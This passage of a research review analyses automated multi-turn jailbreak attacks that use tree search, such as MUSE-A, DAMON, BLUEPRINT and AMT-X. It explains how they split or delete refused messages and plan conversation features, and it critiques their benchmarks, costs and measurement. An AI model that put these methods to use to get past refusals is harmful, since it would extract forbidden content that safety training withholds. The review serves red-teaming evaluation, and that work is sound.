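$$E(s)\leftarrow\frac{E(s)\,N(s)+E(c)}{N(s)+1},\qquad N(s)\leftarrow N(s)+1.$$

Here $E$ is the score and $N$ the number of visits. If a node has an average of 2 after three visits and its new child scores 4, the average rises to $(2\times3+4)/4=2.5$. Zhang and colleagues apply the same formula up to the root, but leave it unclear whether each ancestor receives the new child's score or the updated average of the node below it. The second reading dilutes the score further at each level. For a grandparent with an average of 2 after seven visits, averaging in the child's score of 4 gives 2.25, while averaging in the parent's new average of 2.5 gives only 2.06.

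DAMON stops expanding a node when the target has refused none of the messages in it. A dialogue that scored 5 would already have ended the search. If the target has answered every message and the score is still below 5, the messages have usually drifted so far from the original request that the answers are harmless. Zhang and colleagues argue that splitting these messages further is unlikely to bring the conversation back to its goal. A refusal suggests that the message is still close enough to the goal for the target to detect it.

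The rule also closes some dialogues that almost succeeded. A dialogue with a score of 4 and no refusals may need only one more question, but DAMON can't add one because its only action is to split refused messages.

DAMON adapts to the target less than the "dialogue-aware" in its name suggests. The attacker model splits a message based on the message's text, not the target's reply, and Zhang and colleagues store the splits and reuse them against other targets. The target's replies affect the search through the position of the first refusal, which determines where the next split happens, and through the content that the judge scores.

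### BLUEPRINT: a plan for up to four turns

A node in BLUEPRINT is a partial or complete plan of which features each message will have, and it contains no dialogue. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* defines 18 such features, each on or off. A four-turn plan therefore has 72 on-off choices, which allows $2^{72}$ plans, or about $4.7\times10^{21}$. An action changes each of the next turn's choices with probability 0.25, and the program makes sure that at least one feature is on.

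A rollout carries out the plan in a conversation with the target. At each turn, the attacker model writes a background situation that stays consistent through the conversation, then a message with the planned features. The target replies, and the judge scores the reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the score is below 5, the judge also explains why the target did not fully comply, which helps the attacker model write the next message. The plan stays fixed, but the attacker model can adapt its wording to the target's replies. The conversation ends at the first 5 or after the fourth turn, and its final score is the reward.

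BLUEPRINT's tree doesn't store the target's replies. Suppose the target gives a detailed answer at turn 1 and refuses at turn 2. MUSE-A can return to the exact conversation as it stood after turn 1 and try another message. BLUEPRINT can choose a plan with the same first turn and a different second turn, but the attacker model has to write a new first message and the target has to answer it again, so the target may not give the same useful reply. BLUEPRINT's search also can't make the plan for turn 3 depend on what happened at turn 2.

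Plans have advantages too. They are easy to compare across requests and targets, and the method does not need to rewind a chat because each rollout starts a new conversation. In principle, a node's value also averages over different wordings and replies, so it depends less on one lucky answer, but the budget is too small for much averaging. With at most 24 rollouts and up to six children per node, the first-turn plans get about four visits each if the search spreads them evenly, and most later plans get one or none.

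The values also drift as the attacker model learns. BLUEPRINT keeps a pool of turns that scored 4 or 5 and shows them to the attacker model in later rollouts, including those for other requests.

The scale of the reward also affects how widely BLUEPRINT searches. Its exploration constant is 1.1, as in the earlier worked example, but rewards in that example were between 0 and 1. Scores from 1 to 5 cover a range four times as wide, so a constant of 1.1 has the effect of 0.275 on the narrower scale. In the example, a constant of 0.3 kept the search on a failing branch for seven consecutive refusals. DAMON's constant of 1 would correspond to 0.25. Unless the programs rescale the scores first, both searches explore much less than they would with the same constants and rewards between 0 and 1.

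### Four ways to treat a refusal

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) handles refusals more drastically, by deleting the refused turn from the conversation. It divides an attack into five phases, from getting to know the target to asking for the forbidden content. It uses the bandit rule UCB1 to choose among 31 techniques, but builds no tree. In the last three phases, it removes a turn from the history the target reads if the turn scores near zero and also fails the aim of its phase. The removed turn doesn't count against the attack's budget, but the attack may not use the same technique again in that conversation.

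| Attack | Reward after a refusal | What the target reads afterwards | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-A | 0 if every probe in the rollout fails | Refused turns stay in the dialogue, but probes never enter it | UCT chooses a branch again |
| DAMON | Usually a low score from 1 to 5 | New child nodes leave the refusal out | The attacker model splits a refused message |
| BLUEPRINT | 1 or 2 if the refusal comes last | The refusal stays until the conversation ends | The attacker model writes the next planned turn |
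| AMT-X | Near zero | The program removes the refused turn in later phases | UCB1 chooses another technique |

Giving every refusal zero reward is the simplest treatment but the least informative, because it doesn't distinguish a flat refusal from an answer that fell just short, as a graded score does. DAMON also identifies where in the conversation a refusal occurred, which a single score for the whole conversation can't show.

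AMT-X grades refusals in more detail than the other three. After every turn, the attacker model gives the reply separate ratings from 0 to 1 for refusal, cooperation and disclosure of the forbidden content. A long, friendly reply can still disclose nothing, and the separate ratings keep a program from counting it as progress. One early phase tries to draw a clear refusal to find the target's limit, so a refusal counts as success in that phase.

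The final transcript of an AMT-X attack can understate the number of attempts because it omits removed turns. Each removed turn was still a message to the target and used a call. Shen and colleagues cap the total at 15 turns, including one to replace a removed turn.

### Keeping a record of refusals

Going back to an earlier turn erases a refusal from the target's history. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacker model should forget the refusal too. The paper's attack follows a single conversation. A judge gives each turn a risk score from 0 to 100, and the program normally keeps the turn only if it beats the best score so far. If it doesn't, the program removes the turn from the target's history, but a language model adds the turn and the reason it failed to a short summary, which the attacker model uses to try again. Each run may send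 the target at most 20 messages, including those later removed.

The researchers compared the full method with three reduced versions, giving each version five runs per request. The rates are averages over two tests, one against Llama-3-8B and one against GPT-4o.

| Version | Failed turns leave the target's history | Attacker model's record of failures | Success within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
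| Full method | Yes | Summary | 51.1% |
| Explanation instead of summary | Yes | Judge's explanation of each failure | 48.3% |
| No record | Yes | None | 36.1% |
| No removal | No | Summary | 35.6% |

Removing failed turns and also remembering them raised the rate by about 15 points over doing just one of the two. Each did about equally well alone. The study has no version that does neither, so its results don't show whether each part helps a little by itself or only in combination.

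Having a record seems to matter much more than its form. The summary's 2.8-point lead over the plain explanation is too small to mean anything, since one more success in the Llama-3-8B test would shift the average by 3.3 points. That test makes up half of the average, and its success rates move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies 15 requests. The 15-point difference is more substantial, though it comes from two older targets.

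The values and visit counts in a UCT tree show that a branch has failed, but not why, and the attacker model may not receive even that information. MUSE-A's instructions to the attacker model refer to messages that the target refused. DAMON passes on the refused message without the reply, and the pool that BLUEPRINT carries from one rollout to the next contains only high-scoring turns. If the result of Novikova and colleagues also holds for tree search, DAMON and BLUEPRINT discard information that would help the attacker model write better messages.

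A record can also make an attack lose track of the original request. In unsuccessful runs, the attacker model repeatedly changed the subject, and the summary then listed the new subject as the productive direction. DAMON's pruning rule is meant to catch the same drift, but here the attacker's own summary reinforced it. Novikova and colleagues suggest tying the summary to the original request by measuring how far the conversation has moved from it.

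Novikova and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence in which providers keep their own record of refused exchanges and make it available to the model or to a monitor. The customer's program could not delete this record.

### Do partial scores show progress?

DAMON and BLUEPRINT both stop at a score of 5, so every score in an unfinished search is between 1 and 4. These partial scores help UCT only if a branch with an average of 3 is closer to success than one with an average of 2.

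Novikova and colleagues used the logs of their attack to estimate, at each turn, the chance that a conversation would succeed later, given its current risk score. On HarmBench, a conversation that had left the lowest band (0 to 20) was two to five times as likely to succeed later. Further increases in the score added little to the chance of success. For most combinations of target and benchmark, conversations in the top band (80 to 100) did worse than the average conversation.

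They also measured how well the score ranks turns by their chance of later success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.59 to 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5 on the other benchmark. The score can therefore be used to detect when a target has begun to engage with a request, but it is a poor measure of how close the attack is to succeeding.

Part of the weakness at the top of the scale comes from the attack's rule that each turn must beat the best score so far, since almost nothing can beat a 90. About half of all turns failed this test, and between 68% and 94% of multi-turn conversations used up their retries. Conversations that reached the top band without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score lay between 40 and 60. UCT has no such rule and would not stall in the same way. But the flat relationship between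 score and success in the middle of the scale would affect it too, because UCT would keep returning to higher-scoring branches that are little more likely to succeed.

On BLUEPRINT's three more resistant targets, conversations that eventually succeeded already scored 0.64 to 1.58 points higher at the first turn than those that failed. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* attributes part of this gap to some requests being easier than others. That part does not help UCT, which needs a score that separates good branches from bad ones for the same request.

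People also find the middle of the scale ambiguous. Five annotators scored 47 of BLUEPRINT's final replies from 1 to 5 and separately marked whether each was harmful help, giving 234 usable judgments. Annotators gave at least a 3 to every reply they marked as harmful, but 44 of the 142 "not harmful" judgments also came with a 3. Scores of 4 and 5 were much clearer, since 73 of the 75 went to replies marked as harmful. A search that prefers branches averaging 3 may therefore collect replies that many people would consider safe.

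A strict definition of success, by contrast, counts some harmful answers as failures. BLUEPRINT requires a score of 5, but only 45% of the "harmful" judgments came with that score, so the search often continues after the target has given real help. In one run of AMT-X, every attack passed a lenient test that required only one critical element of a usable answer, but a third failed the strict test that required all of them.

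### Misread refusals and lucky replies

DAMON detects refusals by looking for 15 stock words and phrases in the reply, including "illegal". It can therefore mistake a full answer for a refusal if the answer mentions that something is illegal. The program then drops a useful answer from the stored dialogue and splits a message that needed no splitting. If the target changes the subject without using any of the phrases, the program treats the evasion as an answer and closes the node if it finds no other refusal. Phrase matching also did poorly in the JailbreakBench test described earlier. The phrases affect which branches the search explores, but GPT-4o decides which attacks count as successes in DAMON's final count.

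BLUEPRINT instructs its judge to check whether a reply worded as a refusal still goes on to give usable content. AMT-X also has a language model rate the refusal, but that model reads only the first 1,500 characters, so it could mistake a reply that opens with a long apology and then complies for a firm refusal. A separate group of judges scores the reply for success, so the error would mainly misdirect the attack.

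The target's replies to the same message can vary by chance. MUSE-A removes most of this variation by having the target always pick its most probable next word, as HarmBench does. A message that the target would normally answer one time in four may then always fail, and one that it would answer three times in four may always succeed.

DAMON lets the target's replies vary and stores them in the tree. If the target happens to give an answer that helps the attack, that answer stays in the branch and every later node builds on it. An attacker who controls the chat history can continue from the stored conversation, but the same messages may rarely work in a new chat.

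Stopping at the first success favours lucky conversations too. If every conversation has a 5% chance of success, a search that runs 24 of them finds at least one success 71% of the time. The conversation it reports would still work only once in 20 attempts. A tester can check for this by resending the successful messages several times, each time from an empty history.

Repeating the whole attack shows how much its overall success rate varies between runs. Yan and colleagues ran MUSE-A five times on JailbreakBench, and the standard deviation of the success rate was below two percentage points for every target. This is good evidence that the overall rate is stable, but the attacks may have succeeded on different requests or through different conversations each time. Shen and colleagues' results varied more. Three identical runs of AMT-X on 42 pairs of target and request produced complete answers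 in 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of cases, a difference of five pairs between the lowest and highest runs.

### Predicting where a conversation will lead

A reward at the end of a rollout credits every turn before it equally. If a good opening leads into a bad third message, the opening gets a poor score that only more rollouts can correct. MUSE-A's probes detect a success early but give no credit for being close. BLUEPRINT's judge scores every turn, but the search uses only the last score.

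Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, tried to predict a conversation's future from the inside of the target. Their method looks for broader kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions or attempting blackmail, and not for jailbreaks as such. A judge first scores every turn of many test conversations from 0 to 1. The program then works backwards from the end and gives each turn its own score $r_t$ plus 90% of the value of the next turn:

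$$V_t=r_t+0.9\,V_{t+1}.$$

If three turns score 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first two turns get credit for leading to the behaviour that appears in the third. Where a conversation branches, one version of the method averages the values of the next turns, and the other takes the highest.

The second step is to predict these values for new conversations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Jao and Lampinen averaged the activations from one layer over a whole turn and fitted a linear formula that turns them into a predicted value. They call this formula a value probe. It is unrelated to MUSE-A's probe, which is a message to the target. The prediction doesn't change the target and takes almost no extra computation, because the target computes the activations anyway.

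They used the predictions in a beam search. At each of 12 turns, the program held four conversations, tried two new messages in each and kept the four most promising of the eight results. They compared this with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model decides when to continue and when to go back, and gave both methods the same budget of text. The table gives the highest judge score reached in an audit, averaged over 18 behaviours, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model.

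| How the program chooses branches | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, without beam search | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, value probe (average) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, value probe (highest) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as forecaster | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Beam search with randomly chosen branches beat Petri by 0.15 to 0.24, and using value probes to choose the branches added another 0.06 to 0.10. Most of the improvement therefore came from holding several conversations at once, and the rest from choosing which ones to continue. The gain from the probes is the more secure finding, because the random and guided searches scored equal numbers of replies. The comparison with Petri may be affected by the number of replies scored, since the highest of many imperfect scores tends to rise with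 that number.

The probes performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which needed 288 extra calls per audit to forecast where each branch was heading. Probes trained on conversations with the smallest Gemma 3 model worked as well on the two larger ones as probes trained on those models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. Reusing probes across models helps with well-behaved models, which produce too few bad examples to train a probe on.

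Useful forecasts are surprising given the weak risk scores of Novikova and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A risk score rates what the target has just written, while a value probe learns from what happened later in similar conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 was instructed to forecast. The behaviours also differ from jailbreaks, which the target has been trained directly to refuse. The probes also learn from a judge's scores, so they can learn the judge's mistakes.

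The method needs access to the target's activations, so developers can use it on their own models and anyone can use it on models with public weights, but outside testers with only API access cannot. Jao and Lampinen sketch, but have not tested, a version for UCT. It uses the predicted value to give each new node a starting score and to help decide which messages to try first, while the judge still supplies the final reward.

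## Benchmark results for UCT attacks

The studies that introduced MUSE-A, DAMON and BLUEPRINT each tested their attack on several targets with forbidden requests from HarmBench and compared its success rate with those of other attacks, but the studies differ in almost every other way.

| | MUSE-A | DAMON | BLUEPRINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| HarmBench requests | About 200 | About 200 | 80 |
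| Other requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench, 100 from MaliciousInstruct | None |
| Attacker model | Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Success | Safety score below 5 out of 10 | Harm score of 5 out of 5 | Compliance score of 5 out of 5 |
| Search limit | Five turns per conversation | Ten iterations, several conversations in each | 24 rollouts of up to four turns |

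The two counts of about 200 are inferred from the success rates, which differ by multiples of half a percentage point. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other public sets of harmful requests.

### MUSE-A

Yan and colleagues compared MUSE-A with the plain request and with two multi-turn attacks that don't use UCT, Chain of Attack and ActorAttack. These are the success rates on HarmBench, in per cent:

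| Target | Plain request | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | MUSE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average | 3.1 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 37.8 |

The targets refused nearly all the plain requests, but MUSE-A obtained a jailbreak for more than a third of them. Qwen2.5-7B raises the average considerably, and without it MUSE-A averages 27.6% and ActorAttack 11.9%. MUSE-A leads ActorAttack by more than 21 points on each of the three models with public weights, but by only about 5 on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages are lower on JailbreakBench, at 28.6% for MUSE-A, 13.4% for ActorAttack and 1.4% for plain requests.

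Yan and colleagues write that MUSE-A was twice as successful as the best baseline on GPT-4o and six times as successful on Claude 3.5. The GPT-4o figure comes from JailbreakBench (16% against 8%) and the Claude figure from HarmBench (6% against 1%). The ratio for GPT-4o on HarmBench is 1.2, and the ratio for Claude on JailbreakBench is 2. The sixfold lead on Claude is a difference between about 12 successful requests and 2. Yan and colleagues also suggest that larger models are more susceptible, because attacks succeeded more often against Llama-3-70B than against Llama-3-8B. One pair of models is little evidence for that, and the most vulnerable target in the study was a small model.

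Yan and colleagues left single-turn attacks out of the main comparison, although they ran four of them on the same targets for another experiment. Two of these averaged 51.1% and 38.2% on HarmBench, as good as MUSE-A or better, and both beat MUSE-A on Claude 3.5. The MUSE-A results therefore show that a conversation found by search can defeat refusals that hold against a plain request, but not that these models were weaker in conversation than against a single, cleverly written prompt.

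GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 88.8% of verdicts, and the annotators agreed well with one another (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence for the high success rate on Qwen2.5-7B but weak evidence for the 6% rate on Claude 3.5. With about one verdict in nine wrong, a few false positives could account for many of the 12 successes counted on Claude 3.5.

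### DAMON

Zhang and colleagues compared DAMON with six attacks. The two strongest on HarmBench were ActorAttack and MPA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to write single prompts. The rates are again in per cent:

| Target | MPA | ActorAttack | DAMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.0 | 78.5 | 92.0 |
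| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Average | 69.6 | 81.5 | 86.0 |

DAMON leads ActorAttack by 4.5 points on average, and more than half of that lead comes from GPT-3.5. ActorAttack was limited to three conversations of up to five messages for each request, while DAMON could run several conversations in each of its ten iterations. DAMON's larger search brought no visible benefit on GPT-4o, where the two methods differ by only one request in 200.

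DAMON's lead is much wider on AdvBench, where DAMON averages 90.0% against 61.2% for ActorAttack, and moderate on MaliciousInstruct, at 92.0% against 83.4%. The AdvBench sample has only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. MPA also searches a tree, but the comparison with it is uneven on the two GPT models because MPA normally uses the probabilities that the target assigns to its words, and OpenAI's interface did not supply them.

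Zhang and colleagues probably took some of their HarmBench baselines from an earlier paper. Their rates for ActorAttack and a third attack, GCG, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B are identical to those in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ActorAttack. If they did reuse these figures, the tie on GPT-4o is between results from different research groups, which may have tested different versions of the model.

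Three students rated 20 randomly chosen HarmBench cases against GPT-4o. A response counted as a success only if it contained harmful content and answered the original request. By majority vote, DAMON succeeded in 17 cases (85%) and ActorAttack in 15 (75%). This suggests that most of DAMON's successes are real. The sample is too small to rank the two attacks, since a 95% confidence interval around 17 out of 20 runs from about 64% to 95%. The students' 85% is close to the automated judge's 84%, but similar totals don't show that the students and the judge agreed on individual cases.

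### BLUEPRINT

BLUEPRINT's targets are newer. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* compares BLUEPRINT with 11 other attacks and reports the number of successes for each target, with 95% confidence intervals for the success rates.

| Target | Successes out of 80 | Rate | 95% interval | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 | 100.0% | 95.4–100.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 100.0% | 95.4–100.0% | 90.0% |
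| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 98.8% | 93.3–99.8% | 91.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 75.0% | 64.5–83.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 58.8% | 47.8–68.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 42.5% | 32.3–53.4% | 52.5% |

BLUEPRINT averages 79.2%, against 51.4% for the best of the other attacks. The first three targets contribute most to that average but are the least informative about the search, because other attacks also succeeded on at least 90% of requests to them. GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.1 are more informative, and BLUEPRINT leads the best alternative by more than 25 points on both.

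On GPT-OSS-120B, the most resistant target in the study, two single-turn attacks did better than the UCT search over four-turn conversations, with success rates of 52.5% and 46.3%. They led by eight and three requests, so the order could easily change with another set of requests.

The 80 requests are HarmBench's validation set, which Mazeika and colleagues allow to be used for tuning. If BLUEPRINT's settings were tuned on these requests, the rates will be somewhat higher than they would be on new ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the attacker and judge in every test, and in some tests it was also the target.

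The human ratings support the strict definition of success, since none of the 142 "not harmful" judgments came with a score of 5. The 79.2% success rate is less certain, because the same judge gave a 5 to only 54.1% of the final replies when it scored them again outside the search. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* cautions against comparing the two figures directly.

### The uncounted cost of searching

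BLUEPRINT reportedly makes an average of 2.46 calls to the target per request, which the paper describes as the lowest of all the attacks. However, the paper's own table lists one attack at 2.00, and the six figures behind BLUEPRINT's average have a mean of 2.63. More seriously, they count only the calls in the conversation that the search finally selected. The paper acknowledges this and calls the figure an "execution cost".

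For GLM-4.7, the paper also reports an average of 9.1 rollouts per request. Only a score of 5 ends a conversation early, so every unsuccessful rollout takes four calls, and the full search takes an estimated average of about 35 calls per request. The paper reports 3.73 calls for the selected conversation in one table and 2.5 in another, so the search takes roughly 10 to 14 times as many. The estimate would be lower if some rollouts tested plans for fewer than four turns, but it could not fall below 9 calls.

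For the other resistant targets, the failed searches alone give a minimum for the average number of calls per request. A failed search uses all 24 rollouts, or 96 calls. BLUEPRINT failed on 46 of the 80 requests against GPT-OSS-120B, so the average over all 80 requests is at least 55 calls, but the table lists 3.31. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives at least 40 calls instead of 3.30. Each turn also needs at least three calls to DeepSeek-V3.2, for the background, the message and the score.

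The other attacks' calls don't seem to be counted the same way. One attack is listed at 90 calls per request against GPT-5.1, where it never succeeded, so that number can't be the length of a winning conversation. BLUEPRINT may still use fewer calls than some of the others, but the table isn't enough to establish that.

Yan and colleagues count calls per successful attack. MUSE-A averages between 5 and 12 calls on four targets and 26 on Claude 3.5. These averages exclude failed searches, which account for 94% of the requests on Claude 3.5. The paper doesn't list the number of rollouts among its settings, so we don't know how many calls a failed search takes.

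The low averages also suggest that UCT contributed little to many of the successes. If the count includes the probes, a failed first rollout takes ten calls, so a success in any later rollout needs at least 12. The averages for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B are 5.2 and 6.0 calls, so at least 60% of the successes on each target must have come in the first rollout, when UCT had no earlier results to compare.

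DAMON needed fewer than ten attempts on average, but Zhang and colleagues count each evaluation of a complete attack as one attempt. A conversation often has several messages, so ten attempts can easily take 50 calls. One of their comparisons generates six candidates at each step, and if the full method does the same, ten iterations allow up to 60 conversations per request.

### Targets that are now old

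The MUSE-A and DAMON results, both from 2025, are best treated as historical. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Llama 3 and GPT-4o from 2024. Anthropic planned to retire the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2025, according to GitLab's *Remove Claude Sonnet 3.5 due to Anthropic deprecation and retirement* (2025). Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was retired in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists even the later Claude Sonnet 4 as retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original ActorAttack tests.

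Outside researchers can't repeat a test once a company withdraws the model, so they have no practical way to check the 6% figure for Claude 3.5. Anyone with the hardware can still run the Llama and Qwen tests, because those models' weights are public. BLUEPRINT's six targets all date from 2025, so its results are a better guide to more recent refusal training, though they don't directly measure later models.

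### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

The success rates reported on GPT-4o for DAMON (84.0%) and MUSE-A (24.0%) can't be compared directly, since two research groups tested the same attack, ActorAttack, on HarmBench and reported very different rates.

| Target | *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 13.0% |
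| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.5% | 1.0% |

Both groups used GPT-4o as the attacker model and the judge. Their scoring instructions differed, and Yan and colleagues don't state how many conversations they allowed ActorAttack for each request. ActorAttack's scores in the two studies differ by more than most attacks differ from each other. On GPT-4o, MUSE-A scores 4.5 points higher than ActorAttack in its own study, while DAMON scores half a point lower in its own, so comparing each with ActorAttack reverses their order. That ranking is no more reliable than the first, because it depends on both groups having run ActorAttack equally well.

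*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two success rates can be compared. It treats a rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on which requests the testers choose, what counts as success, what the attacker may do, and how the testers combine several tries into one result. If two studies differ on any of these, they may be estimating different probabilities, and a larger sample won't fix that.

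An earlier study reported success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the established one had a single reply. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Extra tries can therefore raise the success rate of almost any attack if the target's replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by sending plain requests to Llama 2 7B, with no attack. They drew 50 replies to each request at a very high level of randomness, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were mild enough that answering them broke no reasonable rule, so the 83% figure overstates the model's failures.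 Still, the experiment shows that an attack with many tries should be compared with a baseline given the same number of tries.

None of the three UCT studies reports a baseline of repeating the plain request. In the MUSE-A tests, repetition would have changed little because the target always picked its most probable next word. The gap between 3.1% and 37.8% is therefore hard to explain by repeated sampling alone. DAMON's targets gave varying replies, and neither its main results nor BLUEPRINT's include the plain request. It is unknown how many of their successes could have come from repeating that request.

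The judge can distort comparisons as well. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a study will report on average is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly marks as jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. Its mistakes lean towards false alarms on one target and missed jailbreaks on the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. MUSE-A, DAMON and BLUEPRINT were scored under three different sets of instructions, so differences of this size between them would mean little.

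### What a success rate can establish

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof", which aims to find an example of a failure rather than measure a rate. For this purpose, the budget size and baseline don't matter, as long as a person confirms that the target gave the forbidden content.

The evidence on this narrower question is strong. Human raters confirmed most of the DAMON cases they saw, and the ratings of BLUEPRINT's replies suggest that harmless answers rarely receive its strictest score. Programs can therefore find such failures without a person writing each message, even in fairly resistant models such as GPT-5.1. The MUSE-A study provides the clearest evidence about refusal training because it also measured how rarely the same targets answered the plain requests.

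The rates don't show how often a failure would occur in ordinary use. Researchers chose the requests because they were harmful, and the attacker model tried each one in many conversations. Most of the attack conversations were unsuccessful. On GLM-4.7, BLUEPRINT ran about 730 conversations for its 80 requests, and 60 of those conversations reached a score of 5, a success rate of 75% per request but about 8% per conversation. On GPT-OSS-120B, the rate per conversation was at most 3%. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that goals fixed in advance do not fully reflect how real attackers behave.

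These comparisons also cannot explain why an attack worked. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* describes its findings as "behavioral rather than causal evidence". A successful search differs from a plain request in its wording, the history the target reads, and the number of tries. Two attacks can also differ in which model writes the messages. Yan and colleagues gave MUSE-A an attacker model without refusal training and ran the rival attacks with GPT-4o, which may have refused to write some of the messages or made them milder. Part of MUSE-A's lead could therefore come from this difference in attacker models rather than from UCT.

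## Controlled comparisons of search, budget and judge

Measuring UCT's contribution requires two versions of an attack that differ only in the rule for choosing the next branch, with the same attacker model, actions, judge and number of calls to the target. If one version uses UCT and the other chooses at random, the gap between their success rates is UCT's contribution. Researchers have run ablations of the UCT attacks, removing one part of a system and running it again, but these change things other than the selection rule.

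### What the ablations removed

Zhang and colleagues ran two reduced versions of DAMON on HarmBench. The version without depth splits the refused request only once. The version without breadth can split messages repeatedly, but only in one way, and it samples six candidate splits each time. The success rates are in per cent:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Average |
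|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAMON | 83.0 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Without depth | 82.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 86.5 | 68.5 | 77.2 |
| Without breadth | 78.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 |

With a single round of splitting, the tree has only one level below the root, so UCT never has to choose between branches. DAMON still succeeds on 77.2% of requests on average. Later rounds add an average of 8.8 points, from 1 point on Qwen2.5-7B to 15.5 on GPT-4o. That gain includes any effect of the extra conversations and finer splitting as well as UCT. Choosing branches at random would probably produce some of the same gain, since it would also allow the extra conversations. UCT therefore contributes at most 8.8 points to DAMON on average, apart from sampling error.

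Having several ways to split a message, rather than one, raises the success rate by about eight points. The true gain may be slightly larger, because for the version without breadth Zhang and colleagues reported the single way of splitting that had the highest success rate. The versions with and without breadth both use UCT, so comparing them does not measure its effect.

The paper also argues that UCT helps because high scores mark conversations that have kept to the original goal, while rarely visited nodes may still succeed after further splitting. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Neither the main text nor the appendix compares UCT with random choice or with greedy choice, which always continues the highest-scoring branch.

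The ablations of MUSE-A and BLUEPRINT remove kinds of action but keep UCT in every version. In BLUEPRINT, the 18 features of a message fall into five families, and the researchers remove one family at a time. They also remove the module that writes the background situation. According to *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, the families differ widely in their effect, and some features can be counterproductive. These ablations help show what the target responds to, but they don't measure how much UCT contributes.

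The same paper attributes BLUEPRINT's efficiency to UCT, which it says concentrates rollouts on promising plans. Its only evidence is the benchmark comparison with other complete attacks, which cannot isolate the effect of UCT's branch-selection rule.

The published algorithm for MUSE-A provides an indirect check. Yan and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for choosing strategies at random, but MUSE-A also chooses actions at random once a rollout leaves the existing tree. The first rollout has no tree to follow, so all its actions are random. The call counts discussed earlier imply that at least 60% of the successes on Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B came in that rollout, so a random search would have found most of the same jailbreaks in its first conversation. UCT may matter more on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where successes took longer to find.

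### What a proper control looks like

Researchers in other fields have run this kind of control. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation* (2026) describes a program that uses search to turn tables of data into an illustrated report. The full system, with ten rollouts, scored 77.9 for overall quality. Its score fell to 70.4 with five rollouts and to 64.5 with a single rollout and no search. Replacing UCT with random selection and no longer passing rewards back up the tree gave a score of 67.3. UCT with five rollouts therefore did better than the random version, even though the paper does not describe the random version as having fewer rollouts than the full system.

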